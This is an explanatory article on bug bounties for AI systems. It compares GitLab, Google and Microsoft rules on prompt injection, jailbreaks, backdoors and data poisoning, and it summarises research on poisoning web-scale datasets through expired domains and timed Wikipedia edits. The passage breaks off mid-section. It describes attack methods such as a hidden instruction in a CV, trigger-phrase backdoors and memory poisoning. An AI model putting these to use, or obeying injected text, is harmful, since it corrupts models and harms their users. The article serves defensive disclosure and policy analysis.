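# Bug bounties for AI systems: paying outside researchers to find misuse risks and data-poisoning weaknesses

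## How bug bounties work, and what changes when the product is an AI system

A bug bounty is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws in its products. Such programmes date from the early 2000s and have grown large. Google paid out $17 million in 2025, more than double the figure of four years earlier, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Organisations offer bounties because developers of large programs never find all their own mistakes before release. An outsider who finds one of the few that others discover can report it to the owner, sell it, publish it or use it, and the payment makes reporting it more attractive.

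For most of their history, bug bounty programmes dealt with ordinary software faults. Since 2021, and mostly since 2023, AI developers have widened them to cover poisoned training data, hijacked assistants and safeguards that users can bypass with prompts. The procedure was designed for stable faults in code, but the newer flaws often lie outside the code and can change.

### The life of a report

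*HackerOne Process*, the public instructions that the developer-tools company GitLab writes for its security staff, describes how a report is handled from arrival to publication. Suppose a researcher discovers that one GitLab customer can read another's private files. She checks the programme's scope, meaning the products and kinds of flaw for which it accepts or rewards reports. Then she writes down the steps that reproduce the flaw and submits them through HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes for other organisations. According to HackerOne, she can earn a reward only if the flaw is in scope, reproducible and previously unknown, and if she follows the programme's rules and keeps the flaw confidential until the programme's owner approves publication.

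The next step is triage, which sorts reports into valid, invalid, duplicate and urgent. HackerOne's staff first try to reproduce each report and pass on those they can confirm. A GitLab engineer on rotation then handles the most severe reports, closes duplicates and invalid ones, and works through the rest from the oldest. The engineer writes a new test rather than running the researcher's demonstration code, which might be malicious. A report can be rejected at this stage because it is out of scope, is harmless, or describes an intended feature. The second person to report a flaw normally gets nothing. But if her report shows a worse effect, GitLab pays her the difference between the rewards for the two severity levels. If it reveals that staff wrongly dismissed the earlier report, they reopen that one and reward her for bringing it back to their attention.

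GitLab scores each report it accepts with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a public formula based on how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is and how much damage it does. The resulting severity determines the size of the reward and the deadline for the repair. The employee handling the report needs one colleague to approve the reward for a low- or medium-severity flaw, and two for a high or critical one. For flaws of medium severity or higher, GitLab pays part of the reward at triage and the rest when the repair ships or after 30 days, whichever comes first. Staff must update the researcher at least once a month. Ninety days after the patch, GitLab makes its own record of the flaw public and decides case by case whether to publish the researcher's report as well.

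The instruction in GitLab's handbook about reproducing faults matters a great deal for AI. Engineers should ideally reproduce a fault before they involve the team that owns the product. GitLab reasons that without reliable steps for reproducing the fault, nobody can find the cause, propose a repair or check that the repair worked.

### Disclosure policies and red teams

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a set of published rules for reporting flaws, with or without payment. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) classifies an AI company's document as a bounty programme if it offers money, as a disclosure policy if it sets scope and rules without offering money, and as a bare security contact if it is only an email address and a few lines of text. A researcher who only wants a flaw fixed may be content with an unpaid disclosure policy, particularly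 if it includes a safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test in good faith.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines red teaming as a structured testing effort, often with adversarial methods, to find flaws in an AI system. It differs from a bug bounty in that the company hires or invites testers it has chosen and can give them access that outsiders don't have. The law firm Burges Salmon describes how such access helped OpenAI. Britain's AI Security Institute tested non-public versions of the company's systems, including variants built to comply with requests, and found more than a dozen weaknesses. Its American counterpart found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and its demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI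 deployed fixes within one business day.

A bounty hunter usually sees only what a customer sees, but a bounty program gives the company many more people, with habits and specialities it would not have thought to hire. The company pays only those who find something, though it has to read every submission.

### Where the attacks strike

Developers first collect data, much of it from the public web. They train a model on that data, often in several rounds, and then release the model. Attackers can target each stage in different ways.

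Data poisoning is tampering with a model's training data so that the model later behaves as the attacker wants. It usually happens when the data is collected. For example, an attacker can buy a lapsed web domain that a training dataset lists as a source and put their own material there. Vassilev and colleagues point out that later rounds of training are vulnerable too, since developers often gather example answers and ratings from large numbers of people, any of whom could be hostile.

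A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. It forms during training, and poisoning the training data is one way to create it. For example, a model might refuse dangerous requests from everybody except a user who includes a certain phrase. A developer who does not know the phrase would see only the refusals. Instead of poisoning a developer's data, an attacker can also publish a model that already contains a backdoor, for others to build on.

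The remaining attacks happen while the system is in use. Prompt injection is text placed in material that an AI system reads and that the system then follows as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in his CV telling the recruiter's software to approve him for interview. Memory poisoning makes such an attack last by planting false or hostile entries in the notes an AI assistant keeps between conversations. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a security researcher describes how his team at Cisco turned a routine developer workflow into a persistent injection in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

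A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should block, such as by presenting a forbidden request as fiction. The attacker is the user, and the victim of a successful jailbreak is likely to be someone who has never used the product. Prompt injection, by contrast, typically harms the person using the system, who may notice and complain.

Bounty programmes do not always distinguish between these terms. HackerOne's *AI Bug Bounty*, a guide for companies, lists "RAG Data Poisoning" as an example of a critical flaw, with a sample reward of $7,000. In this attack, someone overwrites the documents that an assistant looks up while answering, so that every user sees misleading content. Under Vassilev and colleagues' scheme, the attacker controls a resource while the model is in use and has not altered the training data. The owner can quickly restore the documents,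 but correcting something false that a model has learned requires changing the model. Microsoft's severity ratings for AI flaws likewise have a separate category for attacks that manipulate individual responses without changing the model.

### Why AI flaws fit the procedure badly

Ordinary software follows instructions that a person wrote, whereas AI systems, as Piao and colleagues put it, operate on probabilistic rules learned from data. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one attempt and harmful instructions on the next. Suppose a jailbreak works once in twenty attempts, each independent of the others. An engineer who tries it ten times has a 60% chance of seeing nothing (0.95^10) and may well close a valid report as invalid. The engineer would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Checking the repair is just as laborious, because 59 failures in a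 row show, at 95% confidence, only that the success rate is now below one in twenty. The low success rate hardly hinders an attacker, who can run a script overnight. Yet Meta's policy excludes behaviour that "cannot consistently be reproduced", and Piao and colleagues found five companies that gave lack of reproducibility as a reason for exclusion.

Some of the apparent randomness comes from information missing from reports. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts while designing a common reporting form for AI flaws, which they describe in *FLARE-AI*. Developers told them that a useful report needs the model, its version, how the researcher accessed it and the researcher's location. Anthropic's Claude, for instance, comes in several versions and modes, and is available on a website, through a programming interface and inside other companies' products. Most existing forms collect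 only the model's name. HackerOne recommends that companies freeze non-critical updates during a testing period, so that researchers are not testing a system that keeps changing.

Repair is the harder problem. In SQL injection, an old attack on websites, someone types database commands into a form field and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by passing the input separately, so that the database never treats it as a command. David C argues that prompt injection has no equivalent fix, because a language model receives instructions and data as a single run of text and predicts what comes next, with no boundary between them to enforce. He thinks the attack may never be fully preventable and advises designers to limit the damage it can do, for example by withdrawing a model's access to sensitive tools whenever it reads text from a stranger.

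Data poisoning can be hard to undo. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which backdoors survived both further training by downstream users and additional safety training. The only exact method they describe for removing the influence of particular records from a model is to retrain it, either from scratch or from a saved earlier state.

Some researchers dispute that AI flaws are hard to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. They reject Google's position that such fixes take long, cross-disciplinary effort, because some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a fix. A company can train a safety classifier, a separate and smaller model that checks requests and answers, on the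 reported jailbreak. This blocks that jailbreak and some similar ones but leaves the underlying weakness in place. Only testing can show how many similar ones it blocks, and one piece of the pair's own evidence weakens their case. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, each effective across a wide range of forbidden requests, in two of the four leading models tested. If jailbreaks are that plentiful, blocking one kind may not delay an attacker for long.

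Sometimes a product can be misused even though it works as its makers intended, which leaves nothing to repair. For example, an assistant that writes courteous business letters will also write them for a fraudster. GitLab's engineers would close a report of this as describing a feature, while Google calls such cases abuse risks and sends them through a separate channel. Longpre and colleagues prefer a broader term, "flaw", which they define as any conditions or behaviour that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A product can therefore have a flaw even if none of its code is broken. But a triager can apply this definition only if the company's policy is definite enough, and an implicit policy provides little guidance.

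Piao and colleagues also describe a simpler view in which only the result matters, so a command that leaks private data is a vulnerability whatever the mechanism. This view covers the leak but not the fraudster's letter, because no secret was exposed and no account was taken over. For safety problems, HackerOne's approach is to pay a fixed sum for each forbidden result, because many different prompts may lead to the same one. Its example is $250 for getting a system to produce an image containing blood. Such a programme can keep paying for the same outcome without anyone having located a fault.

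### When a bounty pays for itself

The case for proactive bounties predates most of the AI programmes. Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021), in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, wrote that software companies and outside researchers were adversaries at first. Bounties gave the researchers an income and the companies time to fix flaws before the public learned of them. They proposed the same arrangement for bias and safety problems in released AI systems, which at the time came to light mostly through academics and journalists with limited access. They added that developers would still bear the burden of finding problems and should also spend more on doing so before release.

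The argument depends on rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by a second party. If no attacker would ever have found the flaw, the owner gains little beyond peace of mind by paying for the report. The owner must also be able to act on the report. Britain's cyber and AI security agencies made a related point when they welcomed the first bounties for safeguard bypasses. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that the agencies wanted developers to deal with the weaknesses they already knew about before inviting outside researchers to look for more, and warned that a programme does not automatically make a model safer.

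The finder also has to prefer reporting a flaw to publishing or selling it, and money is only part of that. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe researchers who must sign secrecy agreements with no end date before taking part, and who often publish on social media instead. They also cite Anthropic's warning that, without legitimate and well-paid channels, a malicious researcher may have reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market. If someone would have reported the flaw for free, a disclosure policy without a reward would have served the owner just as well.

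An example with invented figures shows how the conditions interact. A company's AI assistant has a flaw. If the company doesn't fix it, there is a 10% chance each year that an attacker will find and use it, causing $400,000 of harm, so the expected loss is $40,000 a year. A researcher reports the flaw, and the company pays them $5,000. For every valid report, the company also reads 40 invalid ones at $150 each, which adds $6,000. It has spent $11,000 to avoid an expected loss of $40,000, which leaves it $29,000 ahead before the cost of the repair.

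The result depends heavily on two of these guesses. The company loses money over the year if the yearly chance of hostile discovery is below 2.75%, or if there are more than 233 invalid reports per valid one, which is more likely now that people can generate plausible reports with AI. But if the company would otherwise have missed the flaw for three years, attackers have a 27% chance of finding it in that time, and the expected loss rises to about $108,000.

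Now let the flaw be one that the company cannot fully repair.

| What the company can do with the report | Expected yearly loss avoided | Reward and triage | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the flaw completely | $40,000 | $11,000 | +$29,000 |
| Nothing | $0 | $11,000 | −$11,000 |
| Block the reported wording, which cuts the yearly chance of an attack from 10% to 9% | $4,000 | $11,000 | −$7,000 |
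| Restrict the assistant's powers, which cuts the harm from $400,000 to $100,000 | $30,000 | $11,000 | +$19,000 |

With these numbers, a response has to remove at least 27.5% of the expected loss to justify the expense. Blocking a single phrase removes far less than that. Restricting the assistant's powers, the kind of measure David C recommends for prompt injection, recovers most of the value even though the flaw remains. The result in the second row would get worse if the researcher published after the customary 90 days and the yearly chance of an attack rose from 10% to 15%. The company would then have added $20,000 of expected loss to the $11,000 it spent.

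The example also assumes that the company bears the harm. With a jailbreak it often will not, because the victims are strangers whose losses affect the company only through lawsuits, regulation or reputation. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits can even discourage bounties, since a written record of a known risk might later help a plaintiff prove negligence. A bounty can therefore be worth its cost to the public but not to the company that has to fund it. This gap widens when several developers' models share a flaw, because the first company to pay for the report protects only its own users unless someone tells the other developers. Longpre and colleagues found that this job usually falls to the researcher.

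## Google's rules: when a data-poisoning report earns a reward

Google runs a separate bounty for abuse risks, including some that GitLab's engineers would classify as features and close. Under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, an abuse risk exists when somebody can harm users or the platform by putting a feature to a use that Google did not foresee. The cause is missing protection rather than a coding mistake, so Google usually keeps the feature and adds safeguards against exploitation at scale.

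One of Google's examples is an app that shows you which of your contacts already use it. Without a limit on lookups, a spammer can use this feature to build a large database of users. In another example, about Google Maps, a report would qualify if it described a technique for shifting a listing's rating with a flood of fake reviews that Google's systems fail to catch, but not if it only pointed out one business whose ratings look fake, since that reveals no method. The attacker in the Maps case changes what other people see without touching anyone's account, which makes it an awkward precedent for the rules on AI.

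Google extended this bounty to generative AI in October 2023. Google vice-presidents Richardson and Hansen (2023) wrote in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI* that the technology raised new concerns, such as unfair bias and model manipulation, and that the company was therefore rethinking how to categorise bugs. Crisp and Keller (2023) wrote in *Establishing Reward Criteria for Reporting Bugs in AI Products* that the reward criteria incorporate what Google's AI red team had learned about the attacks real adversaries were most likely to use.

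### The AI criteria of October 2023

The criteria sort attacks into five kinds. The table paraphrases them; "weights" are the numbers a model learns in training.

| Kind of attack | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Injections the victim cannot see that change the victim's account or assets; injections into tools whose response decides something that directly affects victims; extraction of a product's hidden initial instructions, if they contain sensitive information | Jailbreaks, and false or offensive content in the user's own session |
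| Training data extraction | Word-for-word recovery of training examples that contain sensitive, non-public information | Recovery of public or harmless material |
| Model manipulation | Backdoors and poisoned training data, if the model's output changes a victim's account or data | Backdoors and poisoning without that effect |
| Adversarial perturbation | Inputs that reliably make a security control misclassify something, to an attacker's benefit | Wrong outputs with no convincing route to harm |
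| Model theft | Extraction of the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Approximate copies, and models that are not confidential |

Adversarial perturbation means feeding a model an input that produces a consistent but highly unexpected answer. One example is an altered email that a spam filter always passes as harmless. Google also refuses to pay for issues it already knows about, possible copyright problems, and harmful uses of an AI product that are already possible with other tools. It accepts any other flaw that clearly meets the programme's general standard for a security or abuse issue.

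Nearly every accepted case involves a victim other than the attacker, or a secret that belongs to somebody else. That principle explains most of the table, but not why the test for poisoning is stricter than the test for prompt injection. An injection can qualify if a tool's response leads to a decision that directly affects other people. In David C's example, a job applicant hides a line in his CV to win over the recruiter's software. If the software were Google's, this trick would arguably be in scope. If he got the same result by tampering with the software's training data, the report would also have to show a change to somebody's account or data.

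### Two invented reports

Google's section on model manipulation has two clauses. The backdoor clause covers behaviour that an attacker can reliably trigger with a specific input in a model that Google owns and operates, so it excludes a backdoored model that a stranger publishes for download. The poisoning clause covers attackers who manipulate training data to influence the model's output to a victim. Both clauses apply only if the model's output is "used to change the state of a victim's account or data".

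Suppose a hotel chain plants thousands of flattering descriptions of itself on websites from which Google collects training data. A Google travel assistant trained on them then recommends the chain to everyone who asks about Lisbon. A researcher traces the bias to the planted pages and reports it. She has shown that someone manipulated the training data and that the output now follows the attacker's preference in other people's sessions. The report still doesn't earn a reward, because the assistant only gives advice. A user who follows the advice and books a room changes his own account. The researcher could argue that the model's output was "used" in the booking, but that isn't the natural reading of the rule.

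A panel would probably apply the poisoning clause over the catch-all line, because the clause is more specific and contains the word "only". She could still cite the catch-all line and draw a good comparison to the Maps case, which also involves a technique that distorts what other people see when deployed in bulk and undetected.

Suppose the poisoned model runs an assistant that tidies people's Gmail, and someone has tampered with the model's training examples so that it deletes fraud warnings from a particular bank. The report is in scope because the model's output changes the victim's data.

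The two cases differ in what Google allows the assistant to do, though the attacker may have reached the data in the same way in both. If Google let the travel assistant book rooms by itself, the hotel report would qualify, even with the same planted pages and the same bias in the model. The same clause therefore covers more poisoning as products gain the power to act.

To price the Gmail report, Google's panel would place it on this grid:

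| | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
| Medium probability | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low probability | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

Impact depends on the potential for privacy violations, financial loss and other harm, and on how many users are at risk. Deleting fraud warnings in a product as large as Gmail should count as high impact. Probability depends on what the attacker needs beforehand and on how likely the victim is to notice. The attacker here must get examples into a training set, get them past any filters and wait for Google to train a model on them. These requirements suggest a low probability and a reward of $1,337. But few victims would notice that an email they never saw was missing. If that persuaded the panel to choose medium probability,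 the reward would rise to between $3,133.70 and $5,000. The panel has full discretion, and may pay more for an unusually clever attack or less for one that needs unusual behaviour from the user.

It makes sense for Google to pay less for unlikely attacks, since an attack that hardly anyone can carry out causes little expected loss. But the preparation that makes poisoning unlikely also makes it slow and expensive to investigate, so researchers do a lot of work for a small reward under Google's grid.

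### What Google paid for, and why it left out jailbreaks

In the first year of the AI criteria, Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid over $50,000 in rewards, according to *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024). About one report in six led a product team to add a mitigation, close to the rate across Google's other bounties. If only those reports earned money, the average reward was about $2,100. The figures suggest that AI reports can be as useful as ordinary ones, at least when the scope excludes the hardest kinds, as Google's did.

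Invited researchers earned far more per report. Google (2025) reported that a live hacking event aimed at its language-model products had brought in 35 reports worth more than $87,000. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* records that an invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced over 70 reports and more than $400,000 in rewards. That is roughly $5,700 per report, compared with about $360 under the standing offer in its first year. Google chose the Tokyo participants, so the difference partly reflects their skill. None of these totals separates poisoning from other flaws, so they don't show whether anyone has ever collected a reward under the poisoning clause.

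Brown and Jaycox also explained why jailbreaks earn nothing. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who typed it, which makes its effect on users hard to assess. Google rewards the first person to report a flaw, but it is difficult to tell when two jailbreaks are the same. A model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so fixing them all could be impossible.

The argument about duplicates is the most practical of the three, because a company that cannot recognise duplicates may pay for the same weakness repeatedly. The argument about sessions is weaker. If a jailbroken model helps someone commit fraud, the victim is outside the session, and Google doesn't count them when it assesses impact. Brown and Jaycox conceded that jailbreaks do real harm and that researchers had consistently asked Google to include them. They did not promise to change the scope, but said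 Google would give targeted grants to selected researchers to study jailbreaks and help work out how to grade them and identify duplicates.

Google requires researchers to give it reasonable notice before publishing and time to fix the flaw, but it does not try to control what they disclose afterwards. It describes this policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". This is less restrictive than the open-ended secrecy agreements that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticise.

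### The dedicated AI programme of October 2025

In October 2025 Google moved AI flaws from its abuse bounty into a separate programme. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) announced in *How we're securing the AI frontier* that Google's bounties had by then paid more than $430,000 for AI-related issues. That total seems inconsistent with the earlier figures for the standing offer and the two events, which add up to more than $530,000. Google may not have classed every reward from the events as an AI reward.

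Google reorganised its AI rewards because their scope had caused confusion. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes the managers responsible as admitting that the scope "wasn't always clear". Previously, a researcher who found an AI flaw might have had to guess whether it was a security or an abuse issue. Now a single panel considers both and pays whichever reward is higher. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that an issue counts as AI-related if interaction with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of it.

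Rewards depend on the product and the kind of attack. The flagship tier covers the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps and the core Workspace applications, such as Gmail and Drive. The standard tier covers AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and non-core Workspace applications, and a third tier covers most other AI integrations. The top category of attack, "rogue actions", changes a victim's account or data with a clear effect on security. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists base rewards for this category of up to $20,000 in flagship products and $15,000 in standard ones. Reports of attacks that leak sensitive data earn up to $15,000 in either tier. Multipliers for a report's quality and novelty can raise a single reward to $30,000.

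Three categories rank lower: model theft, attacks that help phishing, and context manipulation (persistently tampering with a victim's AI environment). Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000* gives the maximum reward for each as $5,000. The remaining categories cover weak access controls, unauthorised use of features, and persistent denial of service to users.

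Google's rules no longer seem to have a separate category for training-data manipulation. TechRadar counts eight categories and SecurityWeek describes eight kinds of attack, but neither list mentions training data or backdoors. Rewards now depend on an attack's effect, whatever its mechanism. This is much better for the Gmail report. Deleting a victim's messages fits the description of a rogue action, and Gmail is a flagship product, so the panel could pay up to $20,000 before multipliers, about fifteen times the $1,337 that the old grid offered for a high-impact, low-probability attack.

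The hotel report is no better off. Its nearest category is context manipulation, but the description refers to a victim's own environment, which fits a false entry in one person's assistant better than a change to a model that everybody shares. One could argue that a biased model is a persistently manipulated environment, but even if the panel agreed, the reward would be at most $5,000.

Google still excludes jailbreaks and what it calls alignment issues, cases where a model behaves against its makers' intentions. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine say prompt injections are excluded too, while TechRadar lists them among the flaws covered. The accounts are compatible if Google means to exclude only prompts that people type into their own sessions, since an injection that empties a stranger's mailbox has the effect that the top category rewards.

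In 2026 Google changed related bounty programmes, cutting some Chrome rewards to a tenth of their previous size, SecurityWeek reported. In October it stopped accepting product reports through its open-source bounty, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*.

### Microsoft rated poisoning, then dropped the category

Microsoft took a broader approach at first. Its *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023) introduced a category called model manipulation, which covered data poisoning and model poisoning. Model poisoning meant tampering with the architecture, training code or training settings. Neither required a change to anyone's account. Microsoft excluded attacks that affected only the attacker and assigned a higher severity to those that could affect other users. The hotel report would easily have met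 the condition of affecting other users if it had concerned a Microsoft product.

It would have faced a different obstacle, the standard of proof. The researcher had to demonstrate an effect on the final model that would have been absent without the poisoning. For a backdoor, this meant showing that it persisted into the final model and that specific inputs could trigger it. Strictly, proving this requires comparing a model trained on the tampered data with one trained on clean data. Microsoft can do that, at some expense. An outsider can't retrain Microsoft's model, and a small model trained at home wouldn't prove an effect on the final one. She could instead poison the real training data and wait for the result, but that would be carrying out the attack. Google's rules would certainly forbid it, because they require researchers to target only their own accounts and avoid any activity that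 might damage other users.

Microsoft launched its AI bounty in October 2023 with rewards of $2,000 to $15,000, and high-quality reports of critical model manipulation were among those that earned the maximum, according to ITPro's *New Bing AI bug bounty program offers rewards of up to $15,000*. In November 2024 Microsoft doubled the maximum. It then paid $12,000 to $30,000 for a critical flaw, depending on the quality of the report, $4,000 to $12,000 for an important flaw, and nothing for flaws of moderate or low severity. TechRadar's *Microsoft is paying out some huge rewards for spotting AI security issues* reported that by April 2025 Microsoft was also offering rewards for model manipulation in its business applications.

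The current classification no longer has the category. Microsoft now rates two groups of AI flaws: attacks that manipulate individual responses, and attacks that infer secrets about the model, its training data or other users' inputs. Microsoft doesn't explain the removal in the document, but it may have dropped the category because outsiders could hardly ever prove such a flaw and most reports would be rejected. The removal is serious for researchers because Microsoft's bounty rules tie each reward to a rating of critical or important under this classification. A reward for a poisoning report now depends on Microsoft using its reserved right to classify flaws that the document does not cover.

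Even for prompt injection, Microsoft's ratings have moved closer to Google's test. An injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on their behalf is rated critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and important if the victim has to click. An injection that only influences the output gets no security rating. Microsoft treats misleading output as a content issue, which it may investigate but doesn't grade by severity.

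The two companies differ on model theft and prompt extraction. At least under its 2023 criteria, Google pays for model theft only if the thief obtains the exact architecture or weights, whereas Microsoft's example of model theft is a copy that functions like the original. Microsoft rates such theft as critical if the model's weights are highly confidential. Under the 2023 criteria, Google also accepted reports of extracting hidden instructions that contained sensitive information, but Microsoft says that extracting a service's system prompt is not a vulnerability.

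### Poisoning that misleads without touching an account

The obvious objection to these rules is that much of the damage from poisoning never affects an account. A Microsoft guide to sorting machine-learning flaws (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) gives two examples. In one, attackers submit a legitimate antivirus program as malware, so that a detection model learns to flag it and customers lose their protection. In the other, a company trains a model on futures data from a trusted website. Attackers who break into the website can alter the data as they please, and the model cannot detect the changes.

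Suppose the model in the futures example belonged to Google and gave price forecasts to investors. Under the 2023 clause, a report of the poisoning would earn no reward if the investors placed their own trades, however much they lost. It would qualify if the model traded for them, even if the loss were the same. Marshall and colleagues define the attack by its effect on the model's predictions, so their definition covers both cases.

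Neither Google nor Microsoft denies that misleading output does harm, but Google says a bounty is the wrong way to handle content problems in general. Kotsovinos and Flynn direct such reports to the feedback function inside each product, which records the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need those details to diagnose the behaviour and correct it through further training. Microsoft says it welcomes reports about societal harm and that they help shape its standards in what it calls an emerging space.

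This reply is more convincing for jailbreaks than for poisoning. None of the three reasons Brown and Jaycox gave for excluding jailbreaks applies well to poisoning. Poisoned data affects other people's sessions, not just the attacker's. Duplicates are easier to recognise, because two reports of the same tampered source describe the same flaw. And although there are many possible sources, securing one removes a specific route of attack. The feedback function doesn't help much either, because it records a strange answer and the circumstances in which it appeared, while the valuable part of a poisoning report is the link between that answer and a particular piece of training data. Ordinary users have no reason to look for that link, and a researcher who spends weeks establishing it gets no payment for submitting it through a feedback form.

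A better defence of the narrow clause, though neither company makes it in these terms, is that a change to an account is easy to verify, unlike a biased answer. Models give odd recommendations for many innocent reasons. The web is full of advertising, and a hotel chain's flattering descriptions of itself may just be marketing. Without a firm test, Google could receive many reports blaming bad answers on sabotage, and it would have to investigate its training data to refute each one. At $150 per invalid report, the figure in the earlier invented example, even a quick review would soon become expensive, and tracing an answer to its source takes longer than that.

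Even so, Google's treatment of Maps suggests a workable test. To count as more than a complaint, a report about Maps ratings must describe a method that shifts them through volume and evades Google's detection systems. Google could likewise require poisoning reports to demonstrate a way of getting material past its existing filters and into a training set. The hotel report would then qualify if the researcher could show how the planted pages got through, but a complaint that the assistant seems to recommend one chain too often would not.

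Google also addresses poisoning through supply-chain security, which covers the software, data and models that go into a product. In their 2023 announcement, Richardson and Hansen mention poisoning under this heading and propose technical controls, such as digital signatures that let users check that a model is authentic. These signatures reveal whether someone has altered a model after its maker signed it, but they don't protect against false material that was in the data from the start.

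A researcher who finds a way into a company's training data may do best to leave the model out of the report. Microsoft's 2023 explanation already treated direct modification of a model's stored weights as ordinary tampering, under rules that predate the AI categories. If a storage folder lets strangers overwrite training files, the researcher can likewise report a fault in access control. She then has to prove only that the folder is open, which she can do without poisoning anything.

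## Ways into the training data that outside researchers have reported

Most outsiders who have reported poisoning risks showed that a stranger could change the data but stopped before changing it, roughly as the storage-folder example recommends. An early study of this kind examined datasets that many companies and universities download but none of them controls.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia's snapshots

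In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied how an attacker could alter a training set. In hundreds of earlier papers on poisoning, researchers had assumed that the attacker could already do this and had studied what happened next.

Some of the largest image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage maintainers from distributing the pictures themselves. Anyone who wants the dataset downloads the pictures from the original websites. An attacker who buys the lapsed domain of one of those sites can choose what picture appears at the old address. The caption in the list stays the same, so a model trained on a fresh download learns to connect the new picture with the old description.

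In the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined, between 0.29% and 6.48% of the images were hosted on expired domains, with the highest shares in the oldest datasets. An attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, for $60. New datasets had the same problem. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

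The attack works only if people still download the pictures, so the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests that arrived. Their server answered every picture request with a "not found" message, so nobody received altered data. A notice on each site explained the study and offered to return the domain to its previous owner, but no owner got in touch. The team counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if the visitor requested at least 90% of the dataset's addresses that the team controlled. Even with this threshold, the team counted more than 800 downloads in six months that it could have poisoned.

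The researchers tested the effect on a model separately. They chose images with suitable captions whose domains would have cost $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 of them in a private copy of LAION-400M, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. The replacements made up 0.00025% of the dataset. The attack made the model mislabel a chosen image in the intended way 60% of the time. A second test, which tried to make a content filter flag a chosen image as unsafe, succeeded more than 90% of the time.

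Wikipedia allowed a different attack. Its editors usually remove vandalism within minutes, but many developers train on complete copies of the site, which Wikipedia produces on a fixed schedule. A false edit that is live when the copying program reaches the article stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that they could usually predict when the program would reach an article to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. For other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, partly because the program copies small encyclopedias quickly and predictably. The estimates don't account for Wikipedia's limits on rapid editing or its power to block users, and the team did not expect a real attacker to reach them.

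The team based its estimate on 18 months of public edit records. Planting false edits and timing their removal would have given a more accurate estimate, but the team thought that would be unethical.

The researchers told the maintainers of all ten image datasets about the problem and recommended publishing a cryptographic hash for each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Six datasets did so, including LAION-400M. The team also added an option for checking the hashes to img2dataset, the program responsible for about three quarters of the requests to their domains. The check reliably detects altered files, but it also rejects pictures that websites have resized or recompressed for innocent reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those matched the originals, so enforcing the hashes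 would discard 62% of the pictures still online. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper did not include hashes.

For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or delaying each copy to give trusted editors time to make corrections. They estimated that a five-minute delay would catch 50% of the edits that editors eventually reverse, and a one-day delay would catch 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before publication. Carlini and colleagues don't record any change to the copying procedure.

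It is hard to see who would have offered a bounty for this work. People who give a dataset away often earn nothing from it, and the companies that train on it don't own the list of addresses. Google and NVIDIA, which benefit from clean data, did pay for part of the research through the salaries of several of the researchers.

Carlini and colleagues also looked for signs that someone had already used expired domains this way. In CC3M, they found one domain that had changed hands and now returned different pictures, but its new owner was only showing advertisements. Some people have since openly taken up the idea of poisoning AI models, judging by the TechRadar headline *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*.

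### How many poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to describe data poisoning in terms of the percentage of training data an attacker controlled, such as 0.1% in earlier experiments on language models. Developers train larger models on more text, so an attacker would need more material to reach the same percentage. Larger models would therefore be harder to poison.

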